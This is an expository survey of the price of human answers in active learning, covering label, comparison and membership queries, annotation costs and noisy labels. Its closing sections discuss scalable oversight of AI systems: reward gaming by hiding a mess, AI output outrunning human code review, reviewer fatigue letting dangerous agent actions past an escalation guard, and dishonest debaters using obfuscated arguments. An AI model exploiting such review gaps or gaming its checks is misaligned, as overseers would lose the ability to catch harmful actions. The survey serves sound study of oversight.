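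Even random slips remove most of this advantage. Suppose the woman's label for each flat has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the program asks her for a wanted flat from a list of 1,000 flats, none of which she wants. About 100 of them carry the wrong label, so she can return one of those, and the program learns almost nothing. The program could have got an equally valid answer by asking her to label flats from the list in random order until she labelled one as wanted, which takes at most ten labels on average. The request is therefore worth at most about $10, even in a class where it would be worth $1,005 without the slips.

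When the best rule in the class has a nonzero error rate η, *Robust Interactive Learning* shows that a learner can come within ε of that rate using on the order of *d*η²/ε² class-conditional queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Learning from random labels takes on the order of *d*η/ε² labels, or 1/η times as many. With η = 0.02, the break-even price of a class-conditional query is therefore roughly that of 50 random labels. In classes where the learner can save about as much by choosing which labels to buy, a class-conditional query is worth far less.

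### Comparisons

Suppose the woman gives each flat a score that rises with floor area and falls with rent, both at constant rates. She wants every flat that scores zero or more, so a straight line on a chart of area against rent separates the flats she wants from the rest. As noted earlier, a program that can buy only labels may have to buy one for every flat in the pool. But she could also answer *comparisons*, such as "Which of these two flats do you like more?"

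Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, show that with comparisons, the number of questions for *n* flats falls to the order of log *n*. Their program repeats these steps until it knows every label:

1. Pick 30 of the remaining flats at random and buy their labels.
2. Use at most 30 comparisons to find the wanted flat with the lowest score and the unwanted flat with the highest.
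3. Work out which other labels follow, and set those flats aside.

In step 3, let *q* be the wanted flat with the lowest score, and let *p* and *r* be the corners next to *q* on the smallest polygon around the wanted flats in the sample. Moving from *q* towards either *p* or *r* can't lower the score. The score changes at a constant rate in any direction, so every flat in the wedge between these two directions scores at least as high as *q*, and she must want it. The same reasoning gives a wedge of flats she must not want.

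Only six flats determine the two wedges. From this, Kane and colleagues show that each round has at least an even chance of settling half the remaining flats. On average, the program therefore needs at most 2 log₂ *n* rounds, or 60 log₂ *n* labels and the same number of comparisons. With labels at $1, this gives the following prices:

| Flats in the pool | Labels alone | Labels with comparisons | Comparisons | Break-even price of a comparison |
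|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 600 | 600 | $0.71 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 797 | 797 | about $11.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,196 | 1,196 | about $835 |

If a comparison costs as much as a label, this guarantee is better than labelling everything only when the pool holds more than about 1,230 flats.

Whether comparisons save this much in other classes depends on the *inference dimension*, the smallest number *k* such that any *k* items include one whose label follows from the labels and comparisons of the others. For straight lines on a chart, it is 5. If *k* is finite, a learner can label *n* items with on the order of *k* log *k* log *n* questions. If it is infinite, the learner may need on the order of 1/ε questions even with comparisons.

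Adding a third feature, such as distance from the station, makes the inference dimension infinite. Kane and colleagues construct *n* flats of which she might want none or exactly one. If she wants one, comparisons between the others come out the same way as if she wanted none. To be sure that she wants none, the program has to include every flat in some question. A comparison includes only two flats, so it can replace at most two labels and is worth at most $2, however large the pool is.

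The program again saves questions if the descriptions of the flats are short enough. With *B* bits per flat, it needs on the order of *B* log *n* questions, ignoring smaller factors. Areas in whole square metres and rents in whole dollars have short descriptions. The program also saves questions if no flat has a score too close to zero compared with the others, but only if the number of features is limited. Kane and colleagues construct a set of *n* items, each with *n* + 1 features, that still requires a number of questions proportional to *n* even though every item is well away from the boundary.

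The method also assumes that she can correctly compare two flats with scores of 1.001 and 1.0001. Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, a common model of human choice, she would pick the better one only slightly more than half the time. Since the program looks for the flats closest to the boundary, it may often have to ask about near ties.

### Made-up items and arbitrary questions

If the program may ask any yes-or-no question, it can halve the version space each time, so it needs about log₂|*C*| questions to identify the target. Kane and colleagues call arbitrary questions useless in practice, because a person has to be able to answer them. But this count still sets a limit, because a program restricted to one type of yes-or-no question can't need fewer questions than one that may ask any.

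For rules with a straight boundary in *d* features, labeling a pool of *n* items takes at least on the order of *d* log *n* yes-or-no questions, even if the learner may ask any such question. Kane and colleagues report that Ezra and Sharir's method needs about *d*² log *d* log *n* labels, ignoring smaller factors, if the learner may make up items for the person to label. So if a person can judge made-up items as easily as real ones, an arbitrary yes-or-no question is worth at most roughly *d* log *d* labels, however large the pool is.

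Questions about something other than the items themselves can be worth much more than labels. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* gives an example that we can picture as ten buildings with 1,024 flats each, where the woman wants exactly one flat. Finding it by labelling flats at $1 each can cost $10,239. If the program can also ask whether she wants a flat in a given building, and whether each binary digit of the flat's number is 1, then 20 of these questions are enough, so each is worth up to about $512. They are worth this much even though a question about one building may rule out only a tenth of the flats, and the program may need five such questions to halve the number of candidates. Nobody knows whether an infinite class can also combine such slow halving at the start with a small total number of questions.

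In other classes, the freedom to ask anything is worth almost nothing. Suppose half the agency's alerts come from one building, a quarter from a second, an eighth from a third, and so on, and the woman might want any combination of buildings. If the program buys one label for each of the *n* largest buildings, its error rate is at most 1/2ⁿ. If it asks *n* arbitrary yes-or-no questions instead, there are only 2ⁿ possible sets of answers but 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible combinations of the *n* + 1 largest buildings. For some combination, it must therefore get at least one of these buildings wrong, so its error rate is at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Buying *n* + 1 labels would guarantee an error rate no higher than that. Ten arbitrary questions therefore replace at most eleven labels, so each question is worth at most 1.1 labels, or $1.10.

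### When the learner can't succeed without the question

Sometimes a question type has no break-even price because the cost of learning without it is infinite. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) studies the model in Valiant's 1984 paper, which differs from what we now call PAC learning. The learner receives random examples of wanted items only and can also ask membership queries. Its rule may miss up to a fraction ε of the wanted items, but it must never accept an unwanted one.

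Without membership queries, this is impossible for rules with a straight boundary in two or more features. The program can safely accept a flat only if every rule that fits the examples accepts it, so the flat must lie inside the smallest polygon around the examples. If the flats lie along a curve, this polygon contains no new ones. With membership queries, the program can ask about three made-up flats whose triangle encloses a stretch of the curve. If she wants all three, she must want every flat in the triangle, and if she rejects one, the program learns something about the boundary.

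Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner with membership queries can always succeed for such rules. As ε shrinks, the number of wanted examples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε, but the number of queries grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Membership queries are therefore worth buying at any finite price if the user needs such a rule.

For another very simple class, membership queries don't help. Suppose there are infinitely many flats and the woman wants either all of them or all but one. However many flats the program has seen or asked about, any other flat could be the exception, so the program can't safely accept it. If the stream is spread over enough flats, the program will miss most of what she wants. Hanneke and colleagues show that no finite number of examples and queries is enough for this class, although its VC dimension is 1.

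### Showing a system what to do or comparing its attempts

Similar choices arise when a person teaches a robot or another AI system what to aim for. The system tries to learn a *reward function*, which scores its behaviour according to what the person wants. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare four ways of teaching it:

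- In a *demonstration*, the person shows the best behaviour.
- In a *comparison*, the person picks the better of two attempts.
- In a *correction*, the person improves an attempt.
- In an *emergency stop*, the person halts an attempt that is going wrong.

The main comparison uses a small grid of white and grey cells, where the reward depends on one weight for each colour, and a simulated teacher who makes no mistakes. It measures what share of the possible weights still fit the teacher's answers. With five answers of each type, demonstrations left the smallest share and emergency stops the largest. One demonstration shows that each action in it is at least as good as every alternative the system had at that point, while each of the other answers gives only one inequality.

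Larian and colleagues then varied the number of answers from 1 to 20, averaging over 100 random samples each time. A single demonstration left only a narrow range of weights, and more demonstrations narrowed it little further. Comparisons did nearly as well as demonstrations only with 15 or more answers. Corrections and stops still left a wide range after 20. With unlimited answers, comparisons narrow the range most, because they can also rank two attempts that are both poor or that start in different places.

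These results count answers and don't include prices. To include prices, suppose the budget covers a given number of comparisons, and a demonstration costs as much as 5, 10 or 20 comparisons. The table shows whether spending the whole budget on comparisons or on demonstrations leaves less uncertainty.

| Budget, in comparisons | Demonstration costs 5 | Demonstration costs 10 | Demonstration costs 20 |
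|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Demonstration | Comparisons | Comparisons |
| 10 | Demonstrations | Demonstration | Comparisons |
| 20 | About equal | About equal | About equal |

The break-even price of the first demonstration is roughly 15 to 20 comparisons. I estimated this from the general shape of the results, and the least certain entry is the one for a single demonstration against ten comparisons. A second demonstration is worth much less because the first already provides most of the benefit. With a budget of 20 and demonstrations priced at 5, it may be best to buy one demonstration and spend the rest on comparisons.

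The ranking of question types can change with the task. In a second set of grids, where the system has to reach a goal without touching lava, Larian and colleagues found that the system learned more from randomly chosen emergency stops than from randomly chosen comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the system entered the lava, while the two random attempts in a comparison rarely differed in whether they touched it.

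Asking more questions about a grid is worthless if that grid can't reveal the missing information. For instance, if every possible attempt in a grid has the same contact with lava, even unlimited answers can't show how bad lava is, and the person has to set up another grid. Larian and colleagues also tested a method in which a teacher who knows the right weights picks the most informative grids and answers. Averaged over both sets of grids, this method used 4.9 grids for demonstrations and 6.9 for comparisons. If setting up a grid costs as much as ten comparisons, teaching by comparisons starts with an extra cost of 20 comparisons for the two additional grids.

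## Measuring what a human answer costs, and handling wrong answers

A break-even price is useful only when compared with the actual price. If a request for a wanted alert is worth up to $1,005, the user still has to measure whether it costs $10 or $2,000, because that can't be derived mathematically. The usual method is to time people as they answer and multiply the time by their hourly cost.

### Timing people at work

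*Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (Settles, Craven and Friedland, 2008) timed annotators, the people who label data, on several language tasks. The time varied both between items and between people. It then used a program that predicted how long each item would take and divided the item's expected usefulness by that time. *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop* (Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok, 2012) reports that the predictions on one marking-up task had a high correlation of 0.85 with the true times. Even so, the program learned more slowly per hour than one that took items in random order, and it beat random order only when it was given the true times.

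*A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning* (Tomanek and Hahn, 2010) suggests that dividing scores by time may itself have been part of the problem. A common score measures how unsure the program is about a sentence, from 0 to 1. A sentence scoring 0.9 may teach the program many times as much as one scoring 0.8, but dividing the raw scores by seconds treats it as only slightly more useful, so the program picks short, easy sentences. When Tomanek and Hahn tried this, it did worse than random selection. They then rescaled the scores so that 0.9 counted about seven times as much as 0.8, and the program did better than one that ignored time.

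Tomanek and Hahn had 3,113 newspaper sentences, with recorded times for marking the names of people, places and organisations in each. Three-quarters of the sentences took at most 7.5 seconds, but almost one in ten took more than 15. To reach the same quality of marking, random selection needed over 6,060 seconds of annotation time and the rescaled program needed 3,410, a saving of 44%. The saving rose to 54% when the annotator marked only the words the program had labelled with low confidence. But the experiment simulated annotation from old records, and the program could look up each sentence's time before choosing it. *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* (Haertel, Ringger and colleagues, 2008) reports a saving of 77%, but that figure also comes from a model of annotation time.

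Clancy and colleagues timed eight co-workers on a similar task, correcting a program's guesses at names. Each person spent 35 minutes on each of two versions. Sentences that slowed one person down often gave another no trouble. The best formula for predicting the times reached a correlation of 0.75, but it used information that isn't available beforehand, such as the number of corrections the person made. In simulations, letting the program pick the sentences it was least certain about saved a lot of work when they measured work in sentences, less when they measured it in words, and none when they measured it in corrections, which track time better than either. They left this way of choosing sentences out of their annotation software.

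The number of clicks isn't a reliable measure of time either. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a 2026 review of tools for outlining objects in images, describes an experiment in which rounds with four clicks took less time than rounds with three.

In the longest of these experiments, described in *How well does active learning actually work?*, Baldridge and Palmer (2009) had only two linguists label the parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. One was an expert in the language and the other was new to it. When the program chose clauses it was uncertain about instead of random ones, its average error for the same amount of labeling time fell by about 6% with the expert and 7% with the newcomer. When the newcomer could see the program's suggested labels, choosing uncertain clauses increased the error by 9%. Baldridge and Palmer suspect that people are most easily misled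 when they trust suggestions the program is unsure about.

Needing fewer labels can therefore save time, but the percentage saved is smaller for time than for labels, and is sometimes zero. Newer work often reports the saving in labels without converting it to time. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing how people and AI systems work together, finds that a program needs 300 labels if it chooses the uncertain cases and 400 if it chooses at random, and calls this a 25% reduction in verification effort. The reduction is 25% only if the uncertain cases take no longer to review than random ones. If they take a third longer, there is no saving. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) notes that research on choosing items still treats the cost of each label as fixed, although experts' budgets are in hours.

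### Why useful items can be the expensive ones

A learner gains most from items whose labels it can't predict, and these often lie close to the boundary between wanted and unwanted items. People find them hard to label for much the same reason. The woman can reject a tiny flat at a glance but has to think about one near her minimum size.

In the binary search over 1,024 alerts, the last five of the eleven questions are all about flats close to her cutoff. If an easy alert takes her 4 seconds and a close call takes 20, the search takes 124 seconds, 100 of them on the last five questions. It would take 44 seconds if every alert were easy. A program that accepts an approximate answer and stops after six labels asks 45% fewer questions and takes 81% less of her time. Even the full binary search is far better than asking at random, which would take about 45 minutes even if every alert were easy.

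People also make more mistakes on uncertain items. Baldridge and Palmer's expert matched an older set of labels about 70% of the time on random clauses and 61% on uncertain ones, and the newcomer's accuracy by the same measure fell from 74% to 60%. (Some of the expert's apparent errors arose because the expert had revised the older analysis.) *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) warns that picking uncertain items can therefore expose a learner to more wrong labels.

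*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) reports how accurately ordinary online workers label text. The workers correctly labelled about 71% of randomly chosen news articles and 66% of uncertain ones. For Wikipedia texts, the figures were 57% and 50%. If every label has the same price, a correct label therefore costs about 7% more for uncertain news articles than for randomly chosen ones, and 14% more for uncertain Wikipedia texts. The results varied a good deal between rounds, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

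### Wages, overheads and tired people

Human answers vary widely in price. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), annotators made quick judgements about objects in photos, taking 16.5 to 21.1 seconds for eleven answers, or under two seconds each. For *MRMR* (2025), a test of expert-level search, annotating one question took ten minutes and checking it took four, which comes to $1.17 and $0.47 at the base rate of $7 an hour. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that producing one reference answer for a web-based task takes three hours, which comes to $45 at $15 an hour. At that wage, a quick judgement about a photo costs less than a cent, so the reference answer costs more than 5,000 times as much.

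Labeling data costs money even when researchers do it themselves. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) estimates the cost of its twelve academic annotators' staff time at about €6,300.

Expertise affects both wage and speed. Baldridge and Palmer's expert averaged 4.1 seconds per word part and the newcomer 8.0, so the expert could earn almost twice as much per hour without costing more per label. But speed also varies between people doing identical work. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of short stories. The fastest had a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest 418. The fastest worker kept a steady pace, and leaving out their ratings changed the results about as much as leaving out a slower colleague's, so speed alone wasn't a sign of carelessness.

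Some costs are shared across many answers. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), some annotators had to reflect on their own experience before they labelled anything, which raised the median time they spent on things other than labelling from 7.9 to 18.6 minutes per session. The extra 10.7 minutes add 64 seconds per item in a session of ten items, but only about six seconds in a session of 100. Waiting time can also be shared. Clancy and colleagues point out that annotators may have to sit idle while a program retrains before choosing its next questions. If retraining takes a minute, it adds a minute to every answer when the program asks one question at a time, but only three seconds when it asks twenty. However, the program then chooses the last nineteen questions in each batch without having learned from the answer to the first.

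Fatigue is harder to price. The story study plotted each person's times to look for it, and *MRMR* advised its annotators to do no more than ten questions a day. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, found that a program made better use of annotators if it took their mood and tiredness into account. However, the annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that tired people make more mistakes, so the result doesn't show how much fatigue costs in practice.

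### When the price depends on the target

Hanneke's 2006 paper leaves open what a learner should do if the price of a question depends on the target. This problem can arise in practice when the learner requests an example. Suppose the woman reads the mailbox in random order, at 4 seconds per alert, until she finds an alert she wants. If she wants a quarter of them, she finds one after about 16 seconds. If she wants none, she reads all 1,024, which takes 68 minutes.

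The program can't look up how long she will take to answer, because that depends on which alerts she wants. It can only assume the longest time under any concept still in its version space, which gives an upper limit. Here the limit is 68 minutes, even if she actually takes 16 seconds. Later answers can lower it. If they show that she wants at least 256 alerts, she will find one after reading at most 769, which takes 51 minutes.

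The bill is also informative, since a quick answer suggests that she wants many alerts. A plan could treat the time she takes as part of her answer. But the lemma behind the GIC compares questions by how many concepts they remove per dollar, and the program can't calculate that ratio until she has finished answering.

*Towards Anytime Active Learning*, by Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic, instead lets the learner limit how long an expert spends on each answer. If the woman stops after ten minutes, the cost of her answer is known in advance. But by then she has read only 150 alerts, so even if she hasn't found one, there may be one among the rest.

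### Questions that get no answer

People can't label some of the items a program makes up, such as many of the handwritten characters in Baum and Lang's experiment. If half the questions are unanswerable but take as long as the others, each usable label costs twice as much. The cost can be even higher in practice, because the program invents items near the boundary between two characters, where they are most likely to be unreadable. If nobody can answer the questions that matter, paying for more of them yields no usable labels.

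People may also decline to answer because they are busy or unsure. In 2008, Donmez and Carbonell proposed *proactive learning*, which drops the assumption of a single teacher who always answers correctly at a uniform price. Their learner chooses the item and the teacher together, based on the value of an answer, its cost, and the chance of getting one. Suppose one teacher charges $3 and always answers, while another charges $1 per question, answered or not. If the second answers 40% of the time, each answer costs $2.50 on average, which is cheaper than the first teacher. If the second answers only 30% of the time, the average rises to $3.33, and the first teacher is cheaper.

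### Asking again

If each of the woman's answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, the program gets through an eleven-question binary search without a mistake only 31% of the time. It can make mistakes less likely by buying several answers to each question and taking the majority. The table shows how many answers per question it needs to reduce the risk of a wrong majority to 1%, if each answer costs $1 and the mistakes are independent.

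| One answer is wrong | Answers needed | Price of a reliable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 3 | $3 |
| 10% | 5 | $5 |
| 20% | 13 | $13 |
| 30% | 31 | $31 |
| 40% | 133 | $133 |

With five answers per question, the binary search costs up to $55 and succeeds about 91% of the time. An expert who is wrong 5% of the time can charge four times as much as someone who is wrong 20% of the time and still be cheaper.

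The program can save money by stopping as soon as one answer is two votes ahead. With a teacher who is wrong 10% of the time, this rule gives the wrong result 1.2% of the time, and the program buys 2.4 answers on average instead of five. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* describes a similar scheme, which collects eleven votes for an ordinary object and up to 44 for an ambiguous one.

But one person's mistakes are rarely independent. When Baldridge and Palmer's expert met the same clause twice, she gave the same labels 88% of the time, although her labels matched the older set much less often. Asking her again would mostly have repeated her disagreements with that set. The extra votes need to come from other people, and even they may share a misunderstanding. In some tasks there may be no single right answer. For example, a majority vote on whether a joke is offensive shows only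 what most people think, however many votes the program buys. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that much of the field wrongly treats all disagreement as error.

### Noise that repetition can't remove

Repeating a question also fails when the woman answers consistently but no rule in the program's class can describe what she wants. Suppose the best rule in the class has error rate ν, and the program must find a rule with an error rate within ε of that. Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that, in the worst case, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to ν²/ε², even if the program chooses which items to ask about.

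This is because the program has to tell two nearly equal frequencies apart. Suppose it has settled everything except ground-floor flats, which make up 21% of the alerts. She wants either 52.4% or 47.6% of them, for reasons the program can't see, and it must keep them all or discard them all. The right choice gives an overall error rate of 10%, and the wrong one 11%. To choose correctly with 95% probability, the program needs about 1,200 labels of different ground-floor flats. If the two error rates differed by half a percentage point instead of one, it would need about 4,500.

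Choosing which examples to label still helps, since a program that received labels at random would need about 5,700 to get 1,200 from the ground floor. But it reduces the number of labels only by a fixed factor, and noise makes high accuracy much harder to reach. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% adds three or four questions to a binary search without noise, but it multiplies the lower bound by 100 when ν is 10%.

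### A labeller who gains from delay

A teacher who earns money for each label has a reason to slow the learning down, especially if the finished program will take over the job. In *The Human-AI Substitution Game*, Yan and Zhang (2024) study a labeller who never lies but can decline to label an item. Declined questions are free, and the labeller earns nothing unless the learner can identify the target in the end.

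They prove that declining can raise the number of paid labels from the order of log *n* to the order of *n* for a pool of *n* items. Suppose the woman wants exactly one of 1,024 flats. The agency has printed ten brochures, each showing half the flats, and no two flats appear in the same combination of brochures. If she says for each brochure whether it includes her flat, the program finds it for $10. If she declines to discuss brochures, the program has to ask about the flats one by one and may pay her $1,023.

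Yet a refusal can give the learner information. In an example from the paper, there are five possible rules and three items. The first two rules differ only on item 1, and so do the third and fourth. If the labeller declines to label item 1, the learner can never tell the rules in either pair apart. Since the labeller has promised that the target will be identifiable, the target must be the fifth rule, and the learner has found it without paying anything.

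Yan and Zhang's method keeps track of the rules that are still identifiable and asks about the item that divides them most evenly. It pays for at most GIC × ln|*C*| + 1 labels, where the GIC now allows the teacher's sheet to include free refusals. If the labeller breaks the promise and no rule remains identifiable, the program detects this and stops. The bound doesn't count time lost on refusals or cover labellers who lie. A fixed fee for the finished rule would remove the incentive to stall.

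### A pilot study before the main budget

A small trial can replace most guesses about prices and error rates:

1. Recruit at least five of the people who will do the main work.
2. For each type of question, time about 100 answers, half on random items and half on items that the learner itself would choose. Record refusals, and log preparation and waiting separately.
3. Mix in items with known answers to estimate the error rate. Repeat some items later, with the same person and with others, to see whether people repeat their own mistakes or share them.
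4. Calculate the effective price of each type of question and compare it with the break-even price.
5. Repeat the calculation after spending a tenth of the main budget, when people have become faster or more tired.

The mean time is a better measure here than the median, because a few very slow answers can raise the total cost without affecting the median. If the standard deviation of the times is about equal to their mean, 100 answers give the mean to within about 20%, which is usually enough to choose between question types. Error rates need more data. Ten mistakes in 100 answers are compatible with a true error rate of about 5.5% to 17.5%, so a reliable answer could take anywhere from three to eleven votes.

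In step 4, the price of a reliable answer is the total time per answer (mean answering time plus overhead) multiplied by the wage and the number of votes, then divided by the share of questions that get an answer. For example, if an answer takes 10 seconds and the wage is $18 an hour, the answering time costs 5 cents. Ten minutes of preparation spread over 100 answers adds 6 seconds per answer, and a one-minute wait after every 20 answers adds 3, which raises the price to 9.5 cents. If people decline 5% of the questions, it rises to 10 cents. With five votes per question, a reliable answer costs 50 cents, ten times the cost of the answering time for a single vote.

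## Why human judgement is the scarce input in overseeing AI systems

The price of 50 cents for a reliable answer was for a question someone could answer in ten seconds. Judging whether a 40-page contract drafted by an AI system protects the client can take a person a day, and the system can draft the next contract in minutes. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for supervising AI systems well when people can check only a small part of what the systems do.

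The argument that human judgement is the scarce input has four steps:

1. Developers can find out what people want only from people's judgements.
2. A judgement costs more as the output gets longer and more specialised.
3. AI systems produce output ever more cheaply.
4. People can therefore check a smaller and smaller share of it.

The first two steps have exceptions and the third needs rewording, but the fourth has already happened in at least one company.

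### A goal that takes hours to check

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans offices. Its owner wants an office they would still be happy with after inspecting it closely for a few hours, but they can't do that after every training attempt. The robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can pass that one by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper suggests a form of interactive learning in which the robot sees its true reward for only a few attempts, ideally ones it chooses, and learns when it can rely on the quicker checks for the rest.

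A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a program could learn to play Atari games and control simulated robots from a small number of human judgements. People watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The program used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like any piece of behaviour, and then practised using those predictions instead of a person's judgements. People judged less than 1% of what the program did. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

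Human judgement was hardly scarce in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing for the same training cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little. The argument that human judgement is scarce now therefore depends on how the price of a judgement and the amount of output to be judged have changed since.

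### Goals that need no judge

Some goals don't require human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that a computer can easily tell who has won a game of Go, which is why a program could reach superhuman strength by playing against itself. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes a similar exception for bank fraud, because a bank usually finds out eventually which cases were fraudulent and can score both its staff and its software against those outcomes.

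The first step applies to outputs without such a score, like the contract or the backflip. Even where a score exists, people's judgements can include information the score leaves out. In a driving game, the program Christiano and colleagues trained on human comparisons did better than a standard program trained on the game's own points, because people gave it credit for getting closer to the cars it had to overtake.

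### From less than a cent to $17.50

Each comparison took Christiano and colleagues' contractors three to five seconds and cost about 0.7 cents. With very short clips, they spent most of that time working out what was happening. The time needed for longer clips grew roughly in proportion to their length.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid freelancers $17.50 per judgement, about 2,400 times as much. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, then decided which of two answers was right. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Most of the price difference comes from each judgement taking over 300 times as long, and the rest from hourly pay being about seven times as high. The freelancers were picked for reliability rather than expertise, so a surgeon's or lawyer's judgement would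 probably cost more. The reference answers for web tasks in the previous section cost $45 each.

For the longest tasks, even specialist organisations often lack human measurements. METR (2026) measures the length of task that AI systems can complete on their own, where length is the time skilled people need. *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, while the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The other 26 times are estimates, and attempting each of those tasks once would take skilled people at least 208 hours in total. This is only indirect evidence for the second step, because METR times people doing the work, and checking finished work is often quicker.

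### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical chief had told them to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them. The average rose from 21.2 per developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total grew more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because more developers were also contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

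| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310. People reviewed more than twice as many, about 211 instead of 89, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. The extra output therefore seems to have received very little extra thought.

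The AI tools didn't get cheaper to use. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19. So the third step is better stated in terms of human effort. With AI, developers produce more code per hour than before, but reviewers don't cover correspondingly more.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly dropped. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that surface late or make the code harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so the shift away from human review may be smaller elsewhere.

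It is less clear whether each piece of AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code. At He and colleagues' company, the number of rounds was the same, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to adoption.

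### When more questions make the reviewer worse

A company could respond by sending more decisions to its reviewers. Turan models a case where this makes the system less safe. An AI coding agent proposes an action, such as deleting files, and a guard program gives the action a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold, the guard *escalates* the action, meaning the agent must wait for a person's approval.

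The reviewer in the model catches every dangerous action until they have handled a certain number of requests, called their capacity. After that, their chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if the guard escalates everything |
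|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The guard lets dangerous actions through if it escalates too little, but if it escalates too much, the reviewer is already tired when the dangerous ones arrive. A question about a harmless action takes only seconds to answer, but it also makes the reviewer's later answers less reliable.

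Turan describes this as a modelling result, not a study of people. He assumed the fatigue curve, and the conclusion follows directly from it. The conclusion also depends on the order of the requests, because an extra request can only harm the review of those after it. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding more at the end of the queue could only catch more dangerous ones. Someone auditing a day's finished work can sort it by risk first, but an agent waiting for permission can't be kept waiting until riskier requests arrive.

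### Debate as a cheaper question

Developers can try to replace a question that takes a person a lot of effort to answer with one that takes less, instead of asking people more questions. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* for this purpose in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person decides who is right.

A lawyer who charges $10 to check a clause would charge $5,000 to check a contract with 500 clauses. In a debate, the first system presents the contract with its reasoning for every clause, and the second points to the clause it considers wrong. The lawyer checks only that clause, for $10. In the terms used earlier, "Is this contract right?" is an equivalence query, for which the second system supplies the counterexample and the lawyer only labels it.

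Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements can stay constant however long the argument is. In one version of their method, the first system states what it had worked out by the halfway point, and the second chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until a single step is left, so an argument of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds. This is much like the binary search in the mailbox, except that the woman had to answer a question at every stage and the person judging the debate answers only one, at the end. The honest system can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. People are needed only in training. Afterwards, the user accepts the first system's answer unless the second objects.

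The proof has several conditions:

- A person with enough time could check the whole argument, step by step.
- Both systems can predict accurately how people would judge any step.
- The person judges the disputed step correctly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues relax the last condition by letting people disagree. In their example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. The system has to predict what share of people would agree about the flaw, such as 75%. If its opponent disputes this prediction, a group of people vote, and the system wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

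This can make debate expensive again. Estimating the 75% to within five percentage points takes about 290 voters. At $10 a vote on a disputed contract clause, they would cost $2,900, more than half the price of checking the whole contract once. The published method requires much greater precision. Its number of votes depends on *K*, which measures how strongly the final conclusion can react to small shifts in people's judgements. When *K* = 1, it uses at least 20 million votes, though a practical version could require less precision. The number of votes also grows with *K*², so debate saves judgements on long arguments only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

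Another open problem is the *obfuscated argument*. A dishonest system may be able to quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent impractically long to find. The opponent may then know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to name the faulty step, which leaves the person with nothing they can check quickly.

### How often the judges are right

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can judge an AI system that is usually right. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to an AI model that was right on 75% of the questions. They would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time.

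Half of the people first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a very short debate. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

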